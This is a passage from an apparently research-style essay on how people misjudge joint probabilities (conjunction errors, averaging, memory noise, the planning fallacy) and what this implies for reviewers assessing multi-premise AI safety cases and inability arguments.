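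If people average to save effort, they should make fewer errors when the task is easy. The students who could see their own component estimates are one example. *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, a conference abstract, gives another. In one experiment, 56 people judged how common certain colours, shapes and patterns were, alone and in combination. People made conjunction errors as often as in the classic problems only when they had to rank several statements at once or remember their earlier estimates. They made fewer errors when they judged just one combination and one of its components.

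### Random errors in memory

Costello and Watts think that people follow the rules of probability but apply them to unreliable memories. To estimate the chance of rain, for example, a person recalls a number of days and counts the rainy ones. The person miscounts each day with a small probability d, taking a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is:

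average estimate = (1 − 2d) × P + d

With d at 0.05, a true probability of 0.90 becomes 0.86 and a true probability of 0.10 becomes 0.14. The errors pull every estimate towards 0.5 rather than cancelling out, because when most days are rainy there are more rainy days to miscount than dry ones. This fits the Basel students' estimates for single draws, which were too low for the 95% boxes and too high for the 20% box.

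Estimates also vary around their average, so a person's joint estimate will sometimes exceed their estimate for a component, most often when the two true probabilities are close. In the simplest version of the theory, this can happen at most half the time. To explain higher rates of conjunction errors, Costello and Watts add extra error for joint events, since deciding whether a day was both cold and windy takes two judgments instead of one. The average joint estimate can then be higher than the average estimate for a component, but only if the true joint probability is below 0.5 and close to that component's probability.

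They tested this theory on experiments by Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in which 90 people looked at sets of 20 coloured shapes and estimated the chance that a random item would have one feature, such as being square, or two, such as being a red square. The theory fitted best with an error rate of 0.05 for single features and 0.09 for pairs.

| True joint probability | First experiment | Second experiment | Theory |
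|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The theory fits the estimates for the lowest probability but not for the middle one. Errors of this kind can pull an estimate towards 0.5 but not past it, so to turn 0.4 into 0.50 people would have to answer completely at random. People estimated the highest probability accurately, but someone judging a good safety argument may not do as well. People could see the red squares on the screen and count them as one kind of object, without combining two probabilities, whereas an assessor has no set of past safety cases in which to count those where every premise held.

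Costello and Watts also object that averaging, even with some random variation added, implies that people make conjunction errors at least half the time. But Fisk and Pidgeon found rates from 7% to 84%, depending on the pair of events. A computer simulation of the noise theory reproduced these rates to within about four percentage points on average. However, the program tried every possible true joint probability for each pair and used the observed error rates as an input, which made a good fit much easier.

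The simulation matches the size of the estimates less well. The table below shows Fisk and Pidgeon's results, averaged over their scenarios, alongside what a weighted average with a weight of 0.8 would give.

| Pair of events | Lower component | Higher component | People's joint estimate | Weighted average | Noise simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
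| One likely, one unlikely | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Both unlikely | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The average of the single estimates closely matches people's joint estimates when at least one event is likely, and the premises of a safety argument are all supposed to be likely. The average fits poorly when both events are unlikely, because people then put the joint estimate below the lower single estimate, as they should.

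Nilsson and colleagues raise a different objection to the noise theory. If random error causes conjunction errors, people whose answers vary more should make more of them. In their first experiment, the correlation between variability and conjunction errors was close to zero (−0.002 in the first round and 0.084 in the second). In the second experiment, six of the 20 students who could see their own component estimates made conjunction errors on more than 90% of the problems in the last round. These six were also the most consistent group, with an average correlation of 0.92 between their answers in the last two rounds, so they seem to have been following a rule.

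Supporters of the noise theory could reply that someone who recalls a great many instances and miscounts a fixed share of them will give steady but biased answers. That would explain a lack of correlation but not errors on nearly every problem.

Costello and Watts's theory has better support from a test that uses "or" as well as "and". For any two events, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). In the simplest version of the theory, the errors on the two sides cancel out, and in their experiments people's estimates obeyed this rule on average. But people's estimates can also obey the rule if they average the two components, giving more weight to the lower one for "and" and the higher one for "or". The rule also implies that the gap between the joint estimate and the lower component equals the gap between the "or" estimate and the higher component. Fisk and colleagues found no correlation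 between these gaps in any of their five scenarios, but only 40 people answered the ordinary "or" questions, so random variation might have hidden a weak correlation.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) presents a related theory in which people imagine possibilities instead of counting memories. To judge how likely an outcome is, a person imagines a few cases and takes the proportion in which it happens. With so few cases, the proportion can easily be 0% or 100%, so the theory includes a prior, a starting assumption that keeps estimates away from the extremes. If someone imagines five cases, all successes, and the prior counts as one more success and one failure, the estimate is 6 out of 7, or 0.86. The fewer cases a person imagines, the more the prior pulls the estimate towards the middle.

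The theory also assumes that each imagined case tends to resemble the one before. An assessor who first pictures a test going as planned may picture several similar successes and never think of the unusual ways it could fail. This could make an estimate too high even when the pull towards the middle alone would make it too low.

### Treating accepted steps as certain

Some conclusions depend on a chain of judgments, each built on the one before. *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) gives the example of an army analyst who uses reports to judge how the enemy has positioned its forces, uses that judgment to decide which warning signs are present, and uses those signs to predict whether the enemy will attack.

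Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, considered whether people simplify such chains by treating the most likely answer at each stage as certain. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the enemy has moved its artillery forward, and a 90% chance of an attack if it has. The chance of both is 72%. An analyst who treats the artillery move as certain will be 90% confident. Someone who averaged with a weight of 0.8 would be 82% confident.

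At first sight, Irvine's participants did something similar. In four of the 12 court cases, each element was more likely than not, but the product of their probabilities was below 50%. In one case, for example, the elements had probabilities of 60% and 70%, which multiply to 42%. 68% of participants said that the buyer should win in all four cases, and 91% said so in at least one. They may have accepted each element and then accepted the whole.

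But averaging leads to the same verdicts, because the average of two numbers above 50% is also above 50%. The other cases help separate the two explanations. On average, people's verdicts matched their own overall probability in 11.2 of the 12 cases, but in only 9.1 did they match a check of whether each element passed 50%. Most people's overall probabilities were also close to the average of the elements. Anyone who treated the first element as certain would have given the second element's probability as the overall one, and only two people did that consistently.

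Irvine showed both probabilities on the same page, which made it hard to forget a doubt about either. A review team may settle one premise weeks before it discusses the next, and may record only that it accepted the premise. This could make people more likely to treat accepted premises as certain, but the court cases can't show whether it does.

### Longer and reordered arguments

The explanations' predictions differ most clearly when someone adds a premise to an argument or reorders its premises. For example, a developer might add an eighth premise with a probability of 0.99 to an argument that has seven independent premises with a probability of 0.95 each.

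| Way of estimating | Seven premises | After adding the eighth | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct multiplication | 0.70 | 0.69 | No |
| Anchoring on the first premise | Between 0.70 and 0.95 | Little change | Yes, if the first premise changes |
| Anchoring on the lowest premise | Near 0.95 | No change | No |
| Averaging | 0.95 | Slightly higher | No |
| Noise, with an error rate of 0.09 | 0.66 | Slightly lower | No |
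| Treating earlier steps as certain | 0.95 | 0.99 | Yes, the last premise counts |

The row for averaging is based on the assumption that people extend the two-premise formula similarly to longer arguments. If they do, a developer could make an argument look stronger by adding a nearly certain premise, even though each added premise is one more thing that can go wrong. The football predictions fit this pattern, since a moderately likely result seemed more likely once people combined it with nearly certain ones.

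Irvine tested the effect of the number of premises in another experiment, in which 766 people read about a dispute over a house with faulty plumbing. Some were told that the buyer had to prove two elements, and others that he had to prove four. They put the chance that he had proved his whole case at 66% with two elements and 68% with four. People did pay attention to the evidence, since those who read a strong version of the buyer's case answered 82% on average and those who read a weak version 53%. People may have thought the elements were partly linked because they came from the same dispute, so it is uncertain how much lower the estimate for four should have been. But Irvine's statistical test ruled out even the smallest drop that multiplying people's own element estimates would have produced. Averaging predicts this lack of a drop, and anchoring on the lowest element would also give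 roughly the same answer for two elements as for four.

Results with chance events are more mixed. Averaging explains why most people preferred Bar-Hillel's seven draws to the single one, because the seven draws' chances average 0.9. The noise theory doesn't explain this, since errors that pull 0.48 towards 0.5 can't push it above the single draw's 0.5. Yet Abel and colleagues found no overestimation for three draws with a 90% chance each. Averaging would give 0.9 instead of the correct 0.73, and the noise theory with an error rate of 0.09 would give 0.69. The results may differ because three draws are few enough for many people to multiply the chances, or at least to notice that the joint chance must fall with each draw.

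There is less evidence on how the order of the premises affects estimates. The court cases suggest that moving a strong premise to the front would change most people's estimates only a little, but each of those cases had just two elements. With seven or more, people might work out the first few steps and guess the rest, as the high school students seem to have done. If an argument starts with three premises at 0.99 and ends with three at 0.85, the product after three steps is 0.97. Reversing the order makes it 0.61. Nilsson and colleagues also suggest that starting with an unlikely event may make people more pessimistic about the next one, and that starting with a likely event may have the opposite effect, but they left that idea for future research.

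## The link to the planning fallacy

People who overestimate joint probabilities should also be too optimistic about their plans. Tversky and Kahneman argued this in 1974, using the development of a new product as their example. The product succeeds only if every event in a series occurs. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all go well is about 60%. Someone who starts at 95% and adjusts too little will overestimate the plan's chance of success.

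They expected people to underestimate risks for the same reason. A complex system, such as a nuclear reactor or a human body, malfunctions if any of its essential parts fails. With 100 independent parts that each have a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is almost 10%, but someone who starts from 0.1% will probably give a much lower estimate. Like a project, a reactor works only if all its essential parts work, but people tend to judge the project by its chance of success and the reactor by its chance of failure.

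Tversky and Kahneman reasoned from experiments with gambles and other probability judgments, such as Bar-Hillel's bets on marbles, and had no data on real projects or reactors. Psychologists have since studied real plans and found that people are too optimistic about them, but errors in joint probability seem to be only part of the reason.

### How late people finish

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term in 1979. In 1957, for example, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Such overruns are common. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a large sample of public and private projects, many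 of which underperformed despite better planning tools. But large projects are poor evidence about how people think, because their backers may give low figures on purpose to win political approval.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied students' everyday work. They first asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada when they would hand in their honours theses. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average but had predicted 33.9. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then. Their predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77).

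Two further studies covered smaller projects, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. This time, students also said how certain they were that they would finish by the predicted time.

| Project | Predicted days | Actual days | Average certainty | Finished in predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | | 30% |
| School project planned for the next week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 74% | 37% |
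| Other project planned for the next week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 70% | 43% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 84% | 44% |

The averages for actual days leave out projects that students never finished, so the real delays were probably longer. Wanting to impress the researchers doesn't seem to explain the optimism. In the study of projects for the next week, students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the others.

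The certainty ratings are the closest thing in these studies to a joint estimate, because finishing on time usually requires several things to go right. They were 27 to 40 percentage points too high, while the Basel students overestimated the chances of pairs of marbles by 17 to 18 points. But Buehler and colleagues didn't ask how likely each step was to go well. Their students may have combined the steps badly, overestimated the chance of each one going well, or forgotten some.

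### Judging from the plan or from similar cases

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of making a forecast. Someone who takes the *inside view* works out from the details of the case how it will unfold, while someone who takes the *outside view* asks how similar cases turned out. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes overly optimistic forecasts to people taking the inside view. They see their problem as unique, base their predictions on plans and scenarios, and neglect the statistics of past cases.

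In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives an example from his own work. His team was writing a school curriculum, and a colleague compared it with other teams that had tried something similar. The comparison gave a grim forecast that proved very accurate, though Kahneman calls the accuracy a fluke. He claims only that this kind of comparison, the outside view, shows roughly where the answer lies if people choose the right group of cases.

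To find out which view people take, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go and only 3% about what might get in the way. Another 7% were about past projects, and most of those were about past successes.

Their next experiment tested whether thinking about the past would help. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group only predicted when they would finish, expecting to take 5.5 days and taking 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. They were still too optimistic, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. A third group recalled their past assignments, worked out when they would finish if this one went the same way, and described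 how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

The third group's predictions were right on average, but individual predictions were no more accurate. They missed by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 days for the students who simply predicted. They were as likely to be too late as too early. If assessors responded in the same way, connecting a premise to past cases would remove some overconfidence without helping them tell good premises from bad ones.

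### Whether the two biases are one

The two biases can produce the same mistake. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and each takes two days with a probability of 0.8 and seven days otherwise. Someone who imagines every step going as it usually does will predict 10 days. But the chance that all five steps take two days is 0.8^5, or about 33%, and the project will take 15 days on average. Predicting 10 days resembles the shortcut in which an analyst treats the most likely answer at each stage as certain, and a person can make this mistake without estimating a probability.

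In other ways, the planning fallacy doesn't look like an error in joint probability. The computer tutorial took only an hour and had three sections, yet students still finished later than they expected. So few steps can hardly explain the delay, most of which must have come from whatever else the students were doing that week. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, distinguish the time people spend working on a task from the time at which they finish it. The finishing time also depends on interruptions, competing activities and procrastination, and people are more likely to be too optimistic about it than about the working time.

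Laboratory tasks leave little room for interruptions. In experiments with such tasks, Handley, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, found little sign of the usual tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. People did so only when a longer task followed a much shorter one, even if the two were unrelated, which suggests that they anchored on the shorter time.

In the experiments with marbles and spinners, people knew every condition and still overestimated the chance that all of them would hold, whereas planners may never think of the condition that causes the delay. The planning fallacy could still be described as an error about joint probability if "nothing else comes up" is counted as another condition. But in a safety argument, overestimating the joint probability of seven listed premises would be a different fault from failing to notice that the argument needs an eighth.

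The planning fallacy also depends on whose project it is. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked other people to predict when students would finish the computer tutorial. These observers made more use of the students' past experience and expected the students to take longer than they actually did. People who judge marbles or spinners have no project of their own, yet they still overestimate joint probabilities. An outside reviewer may therefore be less optimistic than the developer about the developer's plans and still put the joint probability of the premises too high.

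Motivation may partly explain this difference. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that this pleasure outweighs the harm from planning badly. In the experiments it draws on, paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy, and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. Tversky and Kahneman, by contrast, did not think wishful thinking caused the biases they described, and Fischhoff found no sign of it with spinners. A developer eager to release a model resembles someone paid to finish quickly, so its estimates could suffer from wishful thinking as well as those biases.

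People also explain away their past delays. When Buehler and colleagues asked students why they had once finished late, their reasons were more temporary and more specific to that project than the reasons they gave for a friend's delay. So someone can remember a long run of late projects and still see no reason to expect another. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead in 2005 that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. If so, written records should help more than memory.

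### Listing the parts of a task

If people are late because they forget steps, listing the steps should lead to longer estimates. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes experiments in which Kruger and Evans tested this in 2004. In one, people predicted how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates. Psychologists call this kind of listing *unpacking*. Forsyth and Burt reported a similar effect in 2008. In three experiments, people set aside less time for a whole task than the total they set aside for its parts.

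These results are better evidence that people forget steps than that they misjudge joint probabilities. Once people have listed the parts of a task, they only have to add up the times, which most people can do. But a longer list of premises may not lower their estimate of the chance that all the premises hold, because they would have to multiply the probabilities, which many people don't do.

Unpacking doesn't always lengthen time estimates either. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 Italian students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry. Their estimates averaged 8.5 minutes when the question mentioned no part of the work, 12.7 when it mentioned inserting special phonetic characters, and 6.2 when it mentioned adding italics and bold. The students seem to have judged the whole task by the part the question mentioned.

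Estimates also depended on where the named part came in the task. Other students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date after jogging. Their estimates averaged about 74 minutes when the question mentioned taking off their running clothes (the first step), 49 minutes when it mentioned putting on their chosen outfit (the last step), and 58 minutes when it mentioned neither. Naming parts that people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower, had no reliable effect.

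Several other tests of unpacking found no benefit. Wiese and colleagues cite two from 1997, by Byram and by Connolly and Dean. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, had online workers break down a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Wiese and colleagues add that unpacking seems to work less well when a task has few parts, when the parts are easy or when the task is far in the future. Moher also studied the effect of distance in time, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*. According to a conference poster by Carney (2023), unpacking lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty is a matter of chance. Buehler and Griffin found in 2003 that a detailed plan can even make people more optimistic, perhaps because it makes success easier to picture.

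Longer estimates are not always more accurate. Carney did not measure actual completion times, and participants only imagined getting ready for the date. Wiese and colleagues tested a different remedy, planning backwards from the finished task to the present, and compared predictions with results in the last of their four experiments. People who planned backwards predicted later finishing times than those who planned forwards, and their predictions were less biased.

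### Which safety claims are plans

Some premises of a safety argument are plans for what people will do, even if the developer words them as facts. One example is "We will detect a new kind of attack within a day." For that to happen, the monitoring system might have to flag the attack, and someone would have to read the alert and realise that the attack was new. The developer can overestimate the chance that all of this happens in time. It can also forget that the attack might come on a public holiday or during another emergency, just as students forget about the rest of their week when they plan their work.

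A developer that claims it will detect new attacks within a day can check that claim against its own record. Suppose it detected 12 of the last 20 new attacks on its record within a day. Then 60% is a better starting point than an estimate based on the plan, and the developer should have to explain why the next attack will be different. Even that record would be too favourable, because it leaves out attacks that nobody detected. Practice attacks would help fill the gap, since the people who stage them know about every one.

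Some premises describe what a model can do today, not what someone plans to do. If a developer claims that its current model can't carry out a certain attack, that claim is already true or false. The experiments on finishing times are therefore not direct evidence about such premises, though the experiments on joint probabilities still apply when an argument needs several of them. Assessors can also take the inside view of such a premise, for example by studying how carefully the developer ran its tests without asking how often careful tests have missed an ability.

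The premise that later tools won't add a missing skill is harder to classify because it's a forecast mostly about other people's work. The observers in Buehler and colleagues' last study expected other people to finish later than those people actually did. If assessors judge outside researchers in the same way, they will expect new tools to arrive later than they will, and so be too confident that the model will stay harmless. This is speculative, because those observers were predicting when a student would finish a one-hour assignment.

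### The missing record for inability arguments

An outside view of an inability argument would need a set of earlier inability arguments and a way to find out which were right. Wiese and colleagues warn that comparable projects are rarely easy to identify, even for ordinary forecasts. AI developers have revised their judgments about dangerous capabilities, but those revisions don't provide a record of which inability arguments were right.

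In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. The company could not clearly rule out, as it had for all its previous models, that this one would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

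These two cases show that an inability argument for one model may not work for its successor. They don't show that the companies were wrong about their old models, because each company changed its judgment in response to a new model. Both also moved only from "unable" to "possibly able", so the new models may still have been unable.

A developer could build a useful record by retesting each model a year after release, using the best scaffolding and fine-tuning methods then available, and noting whether it could now do something that the safety case had said it couldn't. This would also test whether the one-year margin that Buhl and colleagues suggest is large enough. Without planned retests, no one would learn that a claim was false unless someone happened to find the ability, and few people have a reason to keep testing a model after a better one has replaced it.

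Such a record would stay small for years. If 18 of 20 inability claims survived retesting, the best estimate of the survival rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The claims would also concern different models and harms, and newer models might be harder to test. Even so, a record of whole arguments would have an advantage over estimates for single premises, because nobody would have to combine probabilities to use it.

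## What is known about people who review safety arguments

Safety decisions currently depend on the people who review the arguments, but researchers know very little about how accurate those people are. Most experiments on joint probability have asked students or online workers about marbles, spinners or fictional people, as in the Linda problem. Only one experiment seems to have asked people to judge realistic assurance arguments in which every premise is necessary, and it has usable answers from six students.

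### How reviewers reach a view

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar documents for real systems. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Only five described going through an argument step by step and asking whether the premises support each conclusion, though others may do this without having mentioned it. Twelve had written down possible reasons why an argument might fail, which engineers call *defeaters*.

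One interviewee's organisation had produced a safety case for every release of its product. When its staff first looked for defeaters, they found about 25 problems they had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a team can write several safety cases without noticing serious gaps. It doesn't show whether the team had also combined its premises badly.

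Most of the people Diemert and colleagues interviewed (thirteen) had a negative opinion of methods that calculate confidence as a number. Only two had used one on a real system. One interviewee expected a regulator to ask how anyone had proved a figure like 86%. Another pointed out that two assessors could enter totally different numbers, leaving no way to know whom to trust. The researchers recruited people from their own professional networks, so these views may not be typical.

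If most reviewers work like this, they rarely state a joint probability. They can still overestimate it, but nobody can tell from a verdict such as "acceptable" whether the reviewer was 70% or 95% confident.

Reviewers may form an overall opinion before they consider each premise. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier interviews in which experienced safety experts often judged the evidence as a whole first and gave detailed reasons only when questioned further. Their ways of assessing evidence varied a lot. Someone who works in this order doesn't reach an opinion by averaging or multiplying component probabilities, and the opinion could then act as an anchor, leading the expert to judge each premise more favourably to match it. The interviews didn't test this, and they concerned single pieces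 of evidence, such as a list of hazards, more than whole arguments.

In *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, Strigini (2004) objected that safety cases tend to rely on expert judgment for the hardest questions, usually without any evidence that the expert is good at answering them. He accepted that some kinds of experts are routinely quite accurate, but wanted a record of accurate judgments in similar circumstances. He also called for research into how often safety cases turn out to be right. Twenty years later, nine of the 19 interviewees still worried about how to tell whether a method of assessing confidence gives trustworthy results.

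### The experiment with six students

In *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) developed a method for calculating confidence in a conclusion from ratings of its premises. To adjust and test it, they recruited 31 master's students in information technology, who had a good background in logic and mathematics and attended a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument.

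Each student received five short arguments of the same type. In one of the types, the conclusion holds only if every premise does. For each argument, the students first rated the inference, meaning the reason the premises support the conclusion. They then rated the conclusion for ten randomly chosen sets of premise ratings. This gave 50 judgments per student, and each student later repeated ten of them.

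A rating had two parts. One was a decision, from "acceptable" to "rejectable" in four levels, and the other was the student's confidence in that decision, from "for sure" to "lack of confidence" in six levels. For arguments that need every premise, the method turns these words into numbers and multiplies them:

belief in the conclusion = belief in the inference × belief in premise 1 × belief in premise 2 × …

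If the confidence levels are evenly spaced, "for sure" is 1, "very high confidence" is 0.8 and "high confidence" is 0.6. Suppose the inference is certain and an assessor accepts two premises with very high confidence. Multiplying their values gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is closest to "high confidence". An assessor who averaged their confidence in the two premises would stay at "very high confidence", one level too high by the multiplication rule.

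Cyra and Górski used 24 of the 31 questionnaires. Six of those 24 covered arguments that need every premise to hold. The table shows the typical differences for those six students, with neighbouring levels 1 apart.

| | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Student's judgment compared with the calculated one | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Student's first judgment compared with the repeated one | 0.84 | 0.87 |

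The rule matched the students' judgments about as closely as their own earlier judgments did. However, the experiment can't show whether people combine premises correctly or overestimate the chance that all the premises hold.

The researchers squared each difference, averaged the squares and took the square root, so the result doesn't show the direction of the differences. A student who was always one level too high would get the same result as one who was always one level too low.

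The other problem is that the researchers fitted the rule to the same judgments. They chose the values that brought the rule closest to the students' answers, rather than keeping the levels evenly spaced. Suppose the students had averaged their confidence in the premises and answered "very high confidence" in the example above. Changing the value of "very high confidence" from 0.8 to 0.95 would raise the product to 0.90, which is closest to "very high confidence". The rule would then agree with the students, which would hide their overestimation.

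Cyra and Górski also left out students whose answers seemed unreasonable, such as those who confidently accepted a conclusion after the premises had been confidently rejected. These students may well have been careless, but leaving them out could also have removed the people who overestimate most. Because the premise ratings were random, few of the questions can have resembled a good safety argument, in which every premise is likely.

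Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, write that professionals might judge safety arguments differently from students, and that people in general might judge them wrongly. If people do judge them wrongly, a rule that matches their judgments would be wrong too.

A larger experiment, by Toniolo, Norman and Oren in *Enumerating preferred extensions*, tested how people carry doubt through to a conclusion, although it wasn't about safety. The researchers asked 420 online workers in the United States how likely they would be to believe various conclusions about social media users. Some conclusions involved two kinds of doubt. In the researchers' example, the conclusion that there is a 70% chance that Joe is a Republican holds in only two of six possible worlds. If the two kinds of doubt are independent, multiplying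 the figures gives 0.7 × 2/6, or about 0.23.

People's ratings on a five-point scale correlated at 0.29 with the product of the two numbers and at 0.19 with the percentage alone. When the researchers presented the same information as a set of messages, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. Toniolo and colleagues concluded that people use something like multiplication. But an average of the two numbers would also tend to rise and fall with their product, and a correlation wouldn't change if everyone's ratings were one point too high.

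### Leaving the calculation to a formula

If people are bad at combining premises, a formula might do it for them. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found empirical tests of only two. One test was the student experiment, and the other was a survey about Nair and colleagues' method. In the survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the rest were neutral. The experts had only watched a presentation, so the survey measured their opinion of the method rather than whether it works.

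For nine of the twelve methods, Graydon and Holloway constructed examples with implausible results. In one, a system is safe only if its developers have dealt with all 21 of its hazards. Making the evidence that they had dealt with one hazard almost worthless lowered the calculated support for safety only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway counted 19 of the other hazards as one, the support then fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence were the same. With another method, they reduced confidence that the developers had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

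At least two of the twelve methods use weighted averages, so a formula can contain the same mistake that many people make. The interviewees had good reason to distrust these methods. That isn't a reason to reject the product rule, but the rule can't correct poor estimates of the premises.

### Jurors and claims with several elements

A juror who has to decide whether someone has proved every element of a legal claim faces a task much like a safety reviewer's. In the house-sale experiment in which people gave about the same answer for two elements as for four, Irvine also compared each person's verdict with their own estimates. Forty-one of the 766 participants rated every element more likely than not, but the product of their estimates was 50% or less. Thirty-three of them still decided that the buyer should win.

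Their estimates for the whole case averaged 58% when there were two elements and 73% when there were four, which were at least 8 and 23 points above the product, on average. The group is small, and Irvine selected it because the product was low, so the gap may be larger than for most people. Links between the elements may also justify some of the gap.

Irvine also describes a 1978 study by Goldsmith of Norwegian law students, who are closer to trained assessors. In one case, the students estimated the chance that a cigarette lighter found in a stolen car belonged to the defendant, the chance that the defendant had left it there, and the chance that both were true. Their estimates for both were generally higher than the product of their two separate estimates. But a lighter that the defendant left in the car probably belonged to him, so an estimate above the product could be correct.

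Drawing people's attention to the separate elements of a legal claim may not change their verdict. Irvine gave 93 people one of two sets of legal instructions about a buyer's claim with four elements. One set required a verdict for the buyer if each element was more likely true than not, and the other allowed a verdict against him even then. The buyer won 57% of the verdicts under the first set and 54% under the second, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In a 1990 mock trial by Wiggins and Breckler, asking jurors to decide separate questions before the overall verdict didn't detectably change who won.

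These results make it more plausible that the bias affects judgments about written arguments as well as about marbles. However, jurors are mostly lay people, and legal scholars disagree about whether they should multiply probabilities at all. Some think jurors should instead choose the more plausible of the two sides' explanations. Safety reviewers have less reason to judge this way, since the best available argument can still be too weak to justify releasing a system.

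The doctors and forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's studies made conjunction errors in their own fields, and Frederick and Libby (1986) studied auditors in *Expertise and Auditors' Judgments of Conjunctive Events*. But none of these professionals were judging safety arguments.

### Confirmation bias and the developer's stake

A reviewer who correctly multiplies the probabilities of the premises will still be too confident if those probabilities are too high. One possible cause is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "safety case" narrowly to mean an argument for why a system is safe, so someone writing one already has the conclusion and may look mainly for evidence that supports it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this bias among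 Leveson's criticisms of safety cases and compares those criticisms with the findings of an official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave.

That inquiry followed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers". According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, he considered the use of safety cases a major contributor to the accident. This single case shows that people can accept a very bad safety case, but not how often they do.

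Safety engineers disagree about how serious a problem confirmation bias is in safety cases. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) considers it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but they find the criticism about confirmation bias credible.

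Confirmation bias might also affect people who had no part in writing the argument. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae (2014) summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence instead of challenging them. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who check civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message on the list, reports seeing no difference between assessors who work with safety cases and those in civil aviation, and no systematic bias in either group. This is personal experience, and the two groups could also look alike because they share the same bias.

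Developers also have a stake in the outcome, since a company that wants to release a product benefits when reviewers accept its argument. Strigini notes that an organisation that has put a lot of effort into collecting evidence will want something in return, which can push the argument's writers to claim more than the evidence supports. One of Diemert and colleagues' interviewees said that looking closely at confidence could delay the project, so managers would have to be persuaded to allow it.

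An outside reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the verdict has less of a stake, but still reads a document that mainly gives reasons to believe the system is safe. Even without both pressures, reviewers would still have difficulty combining the premises. If seven independent premises each have a 0.95 chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is 30%. If confirmation bias or a stake in the outcome raises each estimate to 0.97, an assessor who multiplies the estimates correctly will put that chance at 19%, and one who averages them will put it at 3%.

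Defenders of safety cases can reply that a structured argument makes weak premises easier to challenge because, as Strigini points out, other people can check assumptions and reasoning that are stated explicitly. For example, a developer who has to write down that the red team considered every serious threat gives reviewers a claim to challenge, whereas that claim might never appear in a summary of test results. This helps, and may lower estimates that are too high, but mostly for one premise at a time. A reviewer can check seven premises, find each one acceptable and accept the whole argument, much as most of Irvine's participants did.

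### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured whether professional assessors overestimate or underestimate the probability that all of a safety argument's premises hold. The simplest test would be to compare their estimates of this probability with their own estimates for each premise.

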